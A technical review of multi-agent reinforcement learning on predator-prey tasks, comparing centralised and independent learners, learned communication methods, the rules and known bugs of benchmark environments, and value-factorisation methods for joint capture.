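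Three predators started side by side in a corner of a 100-by-100 torus and had 150 steps to catch one prey. Only one predator had to land on the prey to capture it, but the prey moved as fast as the predators and always directly away from the nearest one, so a predator could not catch it alone. When the researchers evolved three predators separately and put them together, all three chased the prey in the same direction and never caught it. To help evolution get started, they began with a prey that stood still and moved on to faster ones as the predators improved.

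The first results appeared in Yong and Miikkulainen's technical report, *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems*. They compared a single network controlling all three predators with three separate networks, one per predator, that evolved side by side and received a common score. Each separate network could see the prey and both teammates, so the two kinds of team had the same information. Yong and Miikkulainen tested each team from nine starting positions of the prey. The single network took 231 generations on average to learn to win from seven of them, and the separate networks took 87. Within 400 generations, the separate networks could win from all nine positions in all five runs, and the single network did so in none.

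This result is surprising at first, because a central controller always knows what every predator will do. The report attributes it to the size of the search. The central network had 30 hidden units with 33 connection weights each, or 990 numbers to tune, while the three separate networks had 330 in total. The separate networks could also specialise. For example, one predator might become a blocker that stays in the prey's column while the other two chase the prey towards it. Once one population leans towards blocking, the others score better by chasing, so the roles develop without anyone assigning them.

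For the later journal version, *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen (2009) first looked for the smallest network of each kind that could solve the task reliably. The central controller now needed only 189 weights, compared with 264 for the three separate networks. It still took longer to solve the task, by 50 per cent according to one figure, though the text describes the separate networks as almost twice as fast. This suggests that much of the earlier gap came from an oversized controller, but some of it remained even when the controller was smaller than the separate networks combined. A hidden unit in the central network affects the moves of all three predators, so a change that improves the blocker can make the chasers worse, which can't happen with separate networks.

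### Joint values that nobody acts on

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) recently returned to this comparison in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, using tables that can be inspected entry by entry. They trained two predators and two prey against each other on walled grids of 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 squares, for 200,000 episodes each. Each independent Q-learner had a table of its own five actions and learned from its own reward. With central Q-learning, a team had one table of its 25 joint actions and learned from the sum of its two rewards. Under both methods, the learners saw the positions of all four animals. The researchers tested both methods for predators and for prey, and varied the animals' speed and whether they could tire.

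Central Q-learning did worse for predators and prey on both grids. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture prey, and its prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of the 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large grid. Five times as much training on the small grid widened the gap. The central learners also coordinated no better on measures such as how often the two predators flanked a prey or gained more as a pair than each did with a random partner.

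One reason is how this version of central Q-learning chose moves. The table held values for joint actions, but each predator chose its own move by averaging over everything its partner might do. Each predator therefore undervalued pairs of moves that work only if both predators make them, a failure called relative overgeneralisation. To address this, the researchers added a version in which the team looked up the best joint action and each predator carried out its part. On the small grid, with faster prey that did not tire, this cut the time to capture from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the large grid, it made the predators 6 to 15 per cent slower than ordinary central Q-learning in every setting.

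The larger grid has about 11.3 million possible states, so a table of joint actions has some 280 million entries. Training lasted 200,000 episodes of at most 200 steps, or at most 40 million steps in total, and the team could update no more than one entry per step. At least six entries in seven were therefore never updated. All entries started at zero and most rewards were negative, so an untried action looked better than almost any the team had tried. In 80 to 94 per cent of visits on the large grid, the joint action rated best was one the predators had never tried in that state. On the small grid, where the table has about 7 million entries, the share was 14 to 27 per cent.

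Many untried actions were tied at zero, so the rule for breaking ties mattered a great deal. The usual code for independent Q-learning picks the first action on the list, which here was a move to the right, while the code for central Q-learning breaks ties at random. With this code, when both sides used the same method, episodes were shorter under independent learning in five of six settings on the large grid. When both methods broke ties at random, episodes were shorter under central learning in five of the six. Shorter episodes are also ambiguous when both sides use the same method, because they can mean better predators or worse prey. Comparisons in which each method plays against both kinds of opponent are more reliable, and central Q-learning lost those.

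The study's results apply less widely than its title suggests. One predator could catch a prey alone, so teamwork was optional. The results also depended on an extra reward that guided the animals towards or away from each other. Without it, the difference between the methods shrank to at most 1.4 steps when predators and prey moved at equal speed and used the same method. And a neural network, unlike a table, can estimate the value of an untried joint action from similar ones.

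These studies appear to conflict with Tan's, but they changed different things:

| Study | What differed between the teams | Could one predator succeed alone? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, joint capture | What each hunter knew about its partner | No | Hunters that knew more, after a slow start |
| Yong and Miikkulainen | One network or three, with the same information | No | Three networks |
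| Atif and colleagues | One joint table or separate tables, with the same information | Yes | Separate tables, with one exception on the small grid |

Tan's independent hunters failed because they lacked information they needed. In the other two comparisons, the central team had no information that its rivals lacked, so centralising could only help by coordinating moves better, and it also made the search harder. None of the three studies tested a central learner with ample experience on a task that needs tight timing, such as four predators closing on four squares at once, where it should have the best chance of doing better.

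### When messages help

Sharing locations can slow learning even when communication carries no penalty. Yong and Miikkulainen also evolved predators that could see the prey but not each other. In the earlier report, these teams learned to win from seven of the nine starting positions in 18 generations, compared with 87 for teams whose members broadcast their positions. In the 2009 study, they needed less than half as long as the broadcasting teams. Their networks were much smaller, with 63 weights in all, and each predator settled into a fixed role. They coordinated by watching the prey. When two chasers drove it north, the blocker needed only to see where it was going.

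The broadcasting teams were more versatile. The same predators could start with two chasers and a blocker and finish by closing in from opposite sides. But broadcasting teams did worse when the prey occasionally made random moves of three steps. They won from 2 to 2.7 of the nine positions, compared with about 4.3 for teams without broadcasts. Only three teams of each kind took this test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

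Yong and Miikkulainen did not expect the same result in the classic game, where the predators must occupy particular squares around the prey. There, a predator needs to know which squares its teammates have taken, and it can't learn this from a fixed role. This is consistent with Jim and Giles's finding that a message board helped predators that had to surround the prey.

In all these cases except the message board, designers chose what the predators sent. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained neural networks that learn what to send. In CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus introduced in 2016, each agent's network keeps a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has seen. At every step, each agent receives the average of its teammates' lists as an extra input. The numbers have no meaning at first. Because they feed straight into the receiver's network, training can trace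 a receiver's bad move back through the message and adjust the sender as well.

IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar presented in 2018, adds a gate that lets each agent decide at each step whether to send its list or stay silent. Agents learn this choice by trial and error, as they learn their moves, and each learns from its own reward. The researchers tested IC3Net on a predator-prey grid where predators with limited vision search for a stationary prey.

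Communication saves the predators search time there. As a rough model, suppose each predator, searching alone, is equally likely to find the prey at any moment up to time T. With three predators, the first finds it after T/4 on average and the last after 3T/4. With ten, the times are T/11 and 10T/11. If the first finder can report the location, the others can stop searching and walk there. The advantage should therefore grow with the size of the team, as long as the walk is short compared with the search. In the experiments, communicating teams needed clearly fewer steps than silent ones, and IC3Net's lead over CommNet appeared on the largest board, with ten predators.

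A predator that can already see the prey learns nothing from a report of where it is, so longer sight or a smaller board removes the benefit of messages. Messages can also hurt the sender when predators compete. IC3Net was also tested on a competitive version of the game in which predators on the prey's square divide the reward. There, a predator that has found the prey loses reward by telling the others, and without a gate to block its messages it would reveal the location anyway.

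Averaging can dilute useful messages. If one of nine teammates has found the prey and the other eight have nothing to report, the useful message makes up a ninth of what the receiver gets. TarMAC (Das et al., 2019) attaches a short label to each message and lets the receiver give more weight to those whose labels match what it needs. But each agent still develops its own way of writing messages, and their meaning changes as its network trains. Receivers therefore face a moving target, as independent learners do with their partners' moves.

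*Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022) addresses that instability by treating messages sent at about the same time as partial views of one situation. Alongside the usual training for reward, the method trains agents to make these messages similar to each other and different from messages sent at other times, which pushes the agents towards a common code. One test was a 7-by-7 predator-prey grid where the predators had to block every exit around the prey, saw only the nine squares around themselves, and could not see one another. A message could carry the positions of both the prey and the sender, and the messages had to help the predators divide the squares around the prey as well as find it. The agents learned faster than those trained with earlier methods and used a more consistent code.

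## The environments in current use and their rules

Most of the experiments described so far ran on boards that the researchers programmed for themselves. Since about 2017, many papers have used ready-made environments instead. An environment is the program that runs the game: it takes the agents' actions and returns their observations and rewards. Five of them appear again and again in recent work on pursuit. These are their standard settings:

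| Environment | Arena | Predators, prey | What a predator sees | Prey | What counts as a catch | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 16-by-16 grid, obstacle in the centre | 8, 30 | 7-by-7 squares | Move at random | Filling all the open sides | 500 |
| Simple tag | Open plane, roughly 2 by 2 units, with two round obstacles | 3, 1 | Everything except the other predators' velocities | Learns, and is faster | Touching | 25 |
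| Catch grid | 10-by-10 grid | 8, 8 | 5-by-5 squares | Move at random | Two neighbours choosing "catch" at once | 200 |
| Communication grid | 5-by-5, 10-by-10 or 20-by-20 grid | 3, 5 or 10, and 1 | Its own square, or 3 by 3 | Stands still | Stepping onto it | 20, 40 or 80 |
| MAgent's pursuit | 45-by-45 grid with obstacles | 25, 50 | 10-by-10 squares | Learn, and are faster | Tagging | 500 |

### Pursuit

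Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer wrote Pursuit for *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to compare ways of training teams of neural networks. It is now part of PettingZoo, a library that gives many multi-agent games the same programming interface. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains PettingZoo, publishes the current rules on its documentation page *Pursuit*.

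Pursuers and evaders start on random squares, and several can share a square. At each step a pursuer stays put or moves up, down, left or right, and the evaders move at random. An evader leaves the board when pursuers or the board's edges surround it on all four sides, so a capture takes four pursuers in the open and fewer at the edge. The game ends when no evaders remain or after 500 steps. Each pursuer observes a 7-by-7 area centred on itself, in three layers that show the walls, the number of pursuers on each square and the number of evaders on each square.

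Each pursuer that helps surround an evader receives a reward of 5, and touching an evader earns 0.01. Every step carries a penalty of 0.1. A pursuer that stayed beside an evader for a whole episode would earn 5 for touching it, the same as for one capture, but lose 50 in step penalties.

Two default settings are easy to misread. `n_catch`, the number of pursuers needed for a catch, defaults to 2 but applies only if the user switches off the surrounding rule. That many pursuers must then stand on the evader's own square. `shared_reward` is on by default and distributes rewards among all the agents, although in the game's description the reward of 5 goes to the surrounding pursuers. Anyone comparing two sets of results needs to know how each team set `shared_reward`.

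Pursuit tests whether agents can surround a target when each sees only part of the board. With 30 evaders on 256 squares at the start, a pursuer away from the edges has five or six in view, so the hard part is getting four pursuers to settle on the same one. Later the pursuers have to search, because a 7-by-7 view covers only 19 per cent of the board and the last evader may be outside all eight views.

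The rules varied even in the original paper. Gupta and colleagues illustrated the game with a 32-by-32 board, randomly generated obstacles and 20 pieces on each side. To compare their approach with an older planning method, they used a 5-by-5 board where two pursuers had to land on the single evader's square. To test scale, they put 200 pursuers on a 128-by-128 board and required at least 16 of them to occupy the same square. PettingZoo's version has also changed. Version 3 corrected an error in the observations, version 4 changed how the game shares rewards and fixed another bug, and version 5 added a view of the whole board for centralised training.

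### The order of two lines of code

The best-documented fault in any of these environments is that Pursuit originally checked for captures too late. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and only then checked whether any evaders were surrounded. Four pursuers could therefore completely surround an evader and receive no reward because it had moved away before the check.

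Because pieces can share squares, a surrounded evader can walk straight through the pursuers. If it chooses among the same five moves as they do, with equal probability, it stays where it is one time in five, and the capture fails the other four times. The reward for closing the last gap therefore depended mostly on chance, and the pursuers could not tell whether a capture had failed because of a bad move or bad luck.

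After finding this problem and a bug in another game, Terry and colleagues developed the agent environment cycle, a model that treats a game as a sequence of turns. In most multi-agent software, all the agents act together and then each receives a single reward that combines the effects of everything that happened during the step. In the agent environment cycle, agents act one after another, the environment has its own turn, and each turn produces its own part of the reward. A pursuer's reward for its own move is therefore separate from what the evaders' random moves then add or remove.

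The fix was to swap two lines of code so that the program checks for captures before the evaders move. Terry and colleagues trained teams four times with and without the change. Average total reward rose by 22.03 per cent with Ape-X DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, and by 16.12 per cent with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

They call the change "reward pruning" and present it as an aid to learning. But it also makes the game easier, because a team with the same policy will catch more evaders under the new order. They appear to compare scores under the old rule with scores under the new one, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better learning. They don't regard the old order as wrong in itself, since a target that moves after its pursuers is realistic. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) use the same case in *PettingZoo* to argue for the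 library's design. The distributed version of the game already includes the swap, so its scores are not comparable with those that Gupta and colleagues reported.

A related fault can affect any grid game where agents nominally move at once, because the program usually updates them one at a time. If two agents head for the same square and the one listed first always gets it, the other has chosen its move from an outdated observation. Terry and colleagues found a bias of this kind, unnoticed for years, in Cleanup, a game about cleaning a river and collecting apples. Swapping the agents' labels changed how much of the river they cleaned.

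### Simple tag

Simple tag belongs to the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of small games in which round agents push themselves around a plane. In simple tag, three predators chase one prey among two obstacles. Researchers at OpenAI and their collaborators released the environment in 2017 along with a training method called MADDPG. Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* documents the current version, which has moved from PettingZoo to a separate package, MPE2.

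The exact numbers are in the program itself, Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*:

| | Predator | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Acceleration | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Top speed | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Reward for each contact | +10 to every predator | −10 |

The obstacles have a radius of 0.2. The agents start at rest at random points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. At each step an agent does nothing or pushes itself left, right, up or down, and an optional setting replaces these five choices with continuous forces. Every agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of everything else. The predators also observe the prey's velocity.

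One step lasts 0.1 units of time, so a predator at top speed covers at most 2.5 units in a 25-step episode, little more than the width of the starting square. A prey running in a straight line gains 0.03 units on the predator every step, and after ten steps the gap has grown by more than twice the distance at which the two touch. A predator therefore has to cut the prey off or rely on an obstacle or a teammate to slow it down.

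The game continues after a predator touches the prey. At every step, each predator receives a reward for every predator touching the prey. If two of the three predators touch it at once, all three receive 20 and the prey loses 20, so the predators together gain three times what the prey loses.

The arena has no walls, but the prey receives a penalty for straying, calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The penalty is zero up to 0.9 from the centre, 1 at a distance of 1.0 and about 2.7 at 1.5, with a maximum of 10. Leaving the arena briefly therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than one contact, and a learning prey can exploit this. The predators receive no penalty for following it out.

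MPE2 adds options that change the game considerably. One restricts each agent's sight to its nearest neighbours. Another ends the episode once predators are touching all the prey at the same time. A third is a training curriculum of progressively harder stages, in which the prey has 50, then 75, then 100 per cent of its normal speed. At 75 per cent its top speed is 0.975, still below the predators' 1.0, so the defining feature of simple tag, a prey faster than the predators, is missing until the last stage.

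Papers have changed almost all of these settings. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) used 60 predators, 20 prey and five obstacles, and showed each agent only the five nearest predators, the three nearest prey and the two nearest obstacles. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) kept the prey faster than the predators but also based the predators' shared reward on the smallest distance between the two groups, so predators can earn some reward for getting closer without touching the prey.

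In *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020), predators and prey had the same speed. The predators saw only their surroundings. The prey saw the whole map and, instead of learning, followed a fixed rule of running from the closest predator.

Episode length also varies. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) trained predators on episodes of 25 steps and evaluated them on episodes of 2,000. They report that the prey's top speed is 25 per cent higher than the predators', but in the distributed code it is 30 per cent higher.

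### The catch grid

In Pursuit and simple tag, a predator catches prey by being in the right place, but on the catch grid it must also choose to make the catch. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) put eight agents and eight prey on a 10-by-10 board with fixed edges. Each agent can stay put or move in one of four directions, and an agent next to a prey can also choose "catch".

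If two agents beside the same prey choose "catch" in the same step, the team receives 10, and the prey and both agents leave the board. If only one does, the team receives a penalty *p*, which Böhmer and colleagues varied from 0 to −2. Because each capture removes two agents, the team can make at most four captures, for a maximum return of 40. The episode ends when no agents remain or after 200 steps.

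The prey picks at random among its available moves and stays still if it has none. The program offers agents only possible actions, so an agent can't choose to enter an occupied square or to catch when no prey is adjacent. Two agents can still choose the same empty square in one step, so anyone rebuilding the game needs a rule for that case. Each agent sees two layers of 5 by 5 squares, one for agents and one for prey. Agents that have left the board receive only zeros.

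Two agents on opposite sides of a prey are two squares apart, which is just within sight. At the moment of a joint catch, both can therefore see the prey and each other, but neither can see the other's next action. The catch grid tests whether agents commit to a catch at the same time, and the penalty sets how much an agent risks by committing alone.

Böhmer and colleagues also ran a version of the predator-prey game in which one agent can catch a prey without a partner. At every step a coin toss sets the reward for a catch to 1 or −1, and a marker in one corner of the board shows the result. Agents can read the marker from only nine of the 100 squares. They don't need to catch prey together, but an agent near the marker has information that would help all the others.

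*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a 7-by-7 board with four predators and four prey that try to avoid them. At least two predators must be beside a prey to capture it. A capture gives a reward of 10, and an attempt by a single predator gives a penalty of 0.5. Predators can see two squares in each direction but cannot see their teammates, so a predator beside a prey can't tell whether a partner is there too without a message.

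### The communication grid

The grid that many papers use to test communication has the simplest rules of the five. It comes from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), which introduced IC3Net. The prey never moves. Each predator starts on a random square and, at each step, moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Once it reaches the prey, it remains there for the rest of the episode. A predator with a vision of 0 sees only its own square, so it can see the prey only by reaching the prey's square. With a vision of 1, it sees the 3-by-3 block around itself. Each square has its own code in the observation, so a predator always knows where it is and can communicate a location to the others.

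A searching predator receives −0.05 per step. What it receives after reaching the prey depends on the setting, where *n* is the number of predators on the prey's square at that moment:

| Setting | Reward per step on the prey |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 × *n* |
| Competitive | 0.05 ÷ *n* |
| Mixed | 0.05 in the written description, 0 by the formula |

Singh and colleagues used the mixed setting, in which teammates neither help nor hurt each other, for their main comparison of methods. They describe a reward of 0.05, but their formula multiplies it by a number that is 1 in the other two settings and 0 in this one, which cancels it. A fast predator does better than a slow one with or without the 0.05, but the scores differ between the two versions.

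The number of predators is also unclear. The written settings give 5, 10 and 20 predators for the three boards, while the results list 3, 5 and 10. A picture of the 10-by-10 board shows five, so the smaller numbers are probably right. This makes the search harder. If predators see only their own squares, teams of 3, 5 and 10 can make between 2 and 2.4 visits per square of the board before time runs out, while teams of 5, 10 and 20 can make four. Duplicated effort does much more harm with the smaller numbers, so messages should help most there.

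The predators only have to find the prey. They don't have to block it or time a strike, and each one can succeed regardless of what the others do. The game therefore measures how well a team passes on information, without also requiring the team to act on it together. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues also made the prey a learner that could send messages but still couldn't move, and it earned 0.05 per step until a predator arrived. The prey learned to stay silent.

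Later papers kept the board but changed other details. *Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) put three predators on the 10-by-10 board instead of the original five, each with a vision of 0. If an episode lasts 40 steps, that team can visit each square 1.2 times on average.

The 7-by-7 grid for contrastive learning described in the previous section is harder because the predators must also block every exit. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses a shared reward of 10 for a capture, −0.5 for a failed attempt and −0.01 for each step, and limits episodes to 200 steps. The prey moves in each of the four directions with probability 0.175 and stays still with probability 0.3.

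### Large populations in MAgent

MAgent is a platform for grid games with large numbers of agents. Its pursuit game, described in Farama Foundation's *Adversarial Pursuit*, has 25 predators and 50 prey by default, and larger maps have more of both. The predators are larger and much slower than the prey. A predator can do nothing, move to one of the four nearest squares, or tag one of the eight nearest, which makes 13 actions in all. A prey can do nothing or move to one of eight squares. Each predator sees a 10-by-10 area, about 5 per cent of the map, and each prey sees a 9-by-9 area. Each observation has five layers showing the obstacles and the position and health of each team. The summary at the top of the Farama page lists nine layers for the predators, apparently by mistake.

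When a predator tags a prey, the predator gains 1 and the prey loses 1. A predator also loses 0.2 for any attempt to tag. If that penalty also applies to successful tags, as the wording suggests, tagging has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above one in five. A tagged prey stays in the game and can be tagged again for the same reward, so the team does best by trapping a prey and tagging it repeatedly for the rest of the 500 steps.

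This game stands out for its scale. Its 25 predators have 13²⁵ joint actions, or about 7 × 10²⁷, which is too many for any method to list. Methods usually have all the predators share one network, or summarise the nearby agents instead of treating each one separately. The prey are agents too, so training usually involves two teams whose policies change at the same time.

### Faster versions

Pursuit and simple tag run as Python programs on the main processor, while the neural networks usually train on a graphics processor. Data has to move between the two at every step, and agents may need tens of millions of steps. Newer versions avoid this transfer because they are written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for graphics processors. The game becomes part of the training program, and thousands of copies can run in parallel on the same chip.

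JaxMARL, a suite of multi-agent games first released in 2023, includes simple tag in this form. *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* (2026) describes BOONTA, a training library that compiles JaxMARL and another multi-agent suite, Mapox, into the training program. BOONTA can also run games written in ordinary Python, but the compiled program then has to call Python.

Reimplementing a game can change how it behaves. Swapping two lines of code in Pursuit raised scores by about a fifth, and a new version has to reproduce many such choices, including the order of updates and how ties are handled. A sensible check is to run the same fixed policies in both versions and compare their scores before comparing learners.

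### One name for unrelated tasks

Papers call most of these games "predator-prey". A simple rule shows how little they have in common. Suppose each predator walks to the nearest prey it can see and stays with it:

| Environment | What the rule achieves |
|---|---|
| Pursuit | A capture when teammates happen to fill the other sides |
| Simple tag | Little, if the prey keeps running |
| Catch grid | A return of 0, because nobody ever chooses "catch" |
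| Communication grid | The best possible moves once the prey is in sight |
| MAgent's pursuit | A return of 0, because nobody ever tags |

The same name thus covers a game that this rule nearly solves and two in which it never scores. A method that improves results on one of them may have no effect on another. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) compared its method with IC3Net on a "predator prey" task with three moving prey, all faster than the predators. IC3Net's own task of that name has a single prey that stands still. The paper points out the difference, but a reader who sees only the two sets of scores could easily take them for results on one benchmark.

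Games with similar rules can still reward different behaviour. MatrixWorld, another grid pursuit environment, also gives a reward of 5 for a capture, but it gives 0.1 for being next to an evader and subtracts 0.05 per step. If it gives the 0.1 at every step, a pursuer that follows an evader without ever catching it gains 0.05 per step, whereas in PettingZoo's Pursuit it would lose 0.09.

Some games called predator-prey are unrelated to Benda's. In meltingpot-pz's *Predator Prey*, the prey gather apples and acorns, rest to recover stamina and shelter on grass that predators can't enter. A predator can eat a prey only if the prey nearby do not outnumber the predators, and the eaten prey returns after 200 frames. The prey therefore gain by staying together, and cooperation matters at least as much for them as for the predators. In floxs' *Predator-Prey*, two flocks compete on a torus, and each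 agent steers by choosing a rotation and an acceleration.

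## Joint capture with a penalty for hunting alone

On the catch grid, a team earns 10 when two predators catch a prey together and pays a penalty when one tries to catch it alone. When the penalty is 2, teams trained with several standard methods get a return of 0 out of a possible 40, because their predators never try to catch anything.

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average result across its partners' actions. While the partners are still exploring, they mostly do the wrong thing, so an agent's part of the best joint action can look worse than a safe action, and the agents drop it. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to research on cooperative co-evolution, the approach that Yong and Miikkulainen used for their three separate networks.

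### Two predators and one prey

Suppose predators A and B both stand beside a prey. Both receive the same reward, where p is zero or negative:

| | B catches | B does something else |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 10 | p |
| A does something else | p | 0 |

Let q be the probability that B catches. A can expect 10q + p(1 − q) if it catches and pq if it doesn't. Catching is better when

q > −p / (10 − 2p)

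which is 1/7 for p = −2. Each predator has six actions. If B's highest estimate belongs to some other action, B catches only when it explores, so q is ε/6. A then needs ε to be above 6/7 before catching looks worthwhile.

Böhmer and colleagues lowered ε in a straight line from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps of training. On that schedule, the window in which catching looks better closes at these points:

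| Penalty p | q must exceed | ε must exceed | Window closes after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.045 | 0.27 | 38,300 steps |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 26,300 steps |
| −1.5 | 0.115 | 0.69 | 16,200 steps |
| −2 | 0.143 | 0.86 | 7,500 steps |
| −5 | 0.25 | 1.5, which is impossible | Never open |

At p = −2, the predators have fewer than 40 full-length episodes to learn that catching prey is worthwhile. At p = −5, a completely random partner is still too unreliable.

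With ε at 0.05, a partner that avoids catching chooses "catch" less than 1 per cent of the time, and A's average reward for "catch" is about −1.9. A partner that prefers catching chooses it 96 per cent of the time, and A's average is 9.5. Both habits are therefore stable, and early training largely decides which one the team ends up with.

Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example with three actions, a joint reward of 3 and a penalty of 6. Trying for the reward is the better choice only if the partner chooses the right action with probability above 2/5. A random partner does so with probability 1/3, so the agents prefer the safe actions from the first step.

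The two-predator example simplifies the grid in three ways. First, a predator beside a prey on the grid can't move onto the prey's square, so it has at most five actions. This lowers the required ε at p = −2 from 0.86 to 0.71, or to 0.43 for a partner in a corner with only three actions. Second, the grid may have more than one partner. With three random partners beside the prey, the chance that at least one of them catches is 42 per cent, although two of them may then catch it without A's help. Third, the example stops after one step, whereas a predator that waits on the grid may take part in a capture later. Waiting therefore has some value too, as soon as the team catches anything.

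### Why more exploration or better credit doesn't solve it

The penalty keeps the predators from learning to hunt by lowering the average that they compute from their experience. Too little exploration does not explain the failure, because when p is 0 they explore in the same way, make joint catches at the same rate early on, and learn to hunt. Longer training makes the estimate of the average more accurate, but the average is still low.

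Relative overgeneralisation causes a shortage of exploration afterwards. When two predators that avoid catching are beside the same prey and ε is 0.05, they make a joint catch about once in 14,400 steps, while one of them attempts a catch alone about once in 60.

Perfect credit assignment would not solve this problem. Suppose A received a difference reward, which measures exactly how much its own choice added to the team's reward at each step. At p = −2, A's "catch" adds 12 when B also catches, because the team gets 10 instead of −2, and lowers the reward by 2 when B doesn't. The average is 12q − 2(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 1/7, the same threshold as before. Below that threshold, A still does better on average by leaving the prey alone.

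Independent learners can escape by being optimistic about their partners. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning, described earlier, do this by ignoring bad results or giving them less weight. Zhu and colleagues propose MaxMax Q-learning, in which each agent learns which states could follow its action, samples some of them and updates its estimate from the best one, in effect assuming that its partners will act well. The derivation assumes deterministic transitions, but prey on the catch grid move at random, so an optimistic predator may mistake luck for a partner's good choice.

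### Adding values and mixing them

Most work on this task uses value factorisation, a form of centralised training with decentralised execution that builds the team's action value from one value function per agent. It works only if the joint action with the highest team value is the one in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action, a condition called the individual-global-max principle.

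The simplest way to satisfy it is to add. In value decomposition networks, or VDN, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, each predator's network turns what that predator has observed and done into one value per action. The team's value is the sum of the values of the chosen actions:

Q(**a**) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Q₈(a₈)

Training adjusts all the networks to bring this sum closer to the reward plus the discounted best sum at the next step. The best sum is easy to find because each predator can maximize its own value separately.

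A sum can't reproduce the payoffs of a joint capture. For any sum, the value of both catching plus the value of neither catching equals the value of A catching alone plus the value of B catching alone. The true figures are 10 + 0 and 2p, so VDN has to compromise, and it fits the joint actions that it meets most often. Suppose p is −2 and each predator catches 10 per cent of the time:

| | True reward | Best fit by a sum | Best monotonic fit |
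|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 10 | −1.34 | 10 |
| One catches | −2 | −0.74 | −0.36 |
| Neither catches | 0 | −0.14 | −0.36 |

The sum gives the best joint action the lowest value of any joint action. When partners choose independently, the best-fitting sum ranks A's actions by the same averages that an independent learner computes, so VDN has the same threshold of 1/7.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a small neural network that combines the individual values. Another network sets the weights of this mixing network based on the full state of the game, so the mixture can differ from one situation to the next. All the weights are zero or positive, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. This property, called monotonicity, means each predator can still choose for itself.

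Monotonic mixing can represent a reward that arrives only when both predators catch (p = 0), but it can't represent any penalty, however small, for catching alone. With a penalty, A's better action depends on what B does, while a monotonic mixture requires one ranking of A's actions that holds regardless. If A's value for "catch" is at least as high as its value for the alternative, the team's value must be at least as high when A catches alone as when neither predator catches, so p would have to be at least 0. If A's value for "catch" is lower, both catching can't be worth more than B catching alone, so 10 would have to be no more than p.

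The last column of the table complicates the usual explanation of QMIX's failures, that it can't represent the payoff. A monotonic mixture can't reproduce all the figures, but the one with the smallest squared error reproduces the 10 and only approximates the rest. In this example, it therefore still favours catching until q falls to about 0.05. QMIX should do better than VDN at p = −2 if it finds this best fit, but neural networks improve by small corrections and can settle into a worse fit close to where they started. The example suggests that this training problem matters as much as what QMIX can represent.

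### Letting the team's value depend on pairs

Deep coordination graphs, or DCG, give up on individual values alone. Böhmer and colleagues add a payoff for each pair of agents:

Q(**a**) = average over agents of fᵢ(aᵢ) + average over pairs of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The sum of individual utilities alone is VDN. The pairwise payoffs have a separate entry for "both catch", so penalties for lone attempts no longer lower its value. Eight predators with six actions each form 28 pairs, which need 28 × 36 = 1,008 payoffs, compared with about 1.7 million joint actions. One network computes the payoffs for every pair from the two agents' histories, so experience from one pair trains the payoffs for all pairs.

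Under DCG, the predators can no longer choose their actions independently, because the best action for one depends on what the others do. They agree on a joint action by passing messages. For each action B could take, A sends B the highest total that A could achieve in response. With two predators, A's message gives 10 for catching and 0 for any other action, so B catches. B sends A the same message, so A catches too. With more agents, they exchange messages over several rounds. The messages are guaranteed to converge only if the links between agents form no loops, though in practice they usually converge even with loops. This message passing requires communication during the game, which VDN and QMIX do not need.

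### Changing what the fit cares about

Other methods keep the individual values and change how training fits them. QTRAN (Son et al., 2019) learns an unrestricted value for every joint action alongside a sum of individual values. The sum has to match the joint value, up to a correction that depends on the situation, only at the joint action that the agents currently prefer. For other joint actions, it may be too high but not too low. Suppose each predator values "catch" at 5 and anything else at 1. The sums are then 10 if both choose "catch", 6 if one does and 2 if neither does, while the true rewards are 10, −2 and 0. These sums meet QTRAN's constraints, and each predator prefers to catch. However, learning the unrestricted joint values takes a great many samples.

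Weighted QMIX (Rashid et al., 2020) also learns an unrestricted joint value, and uses it to set how much each error counts in training. In one version, a joint action gets full weight if it is the team's current choice or looks better than it, and all others get a smaller weight, such as 0.1. In the example above, where each predator catches 10 per cent of the time, there are 18 lone attempts for every joint catch. With a weight of 0.1, those 18 count as 1.8, so the monotonic mixture can get them wrong with less effect on the training loss.

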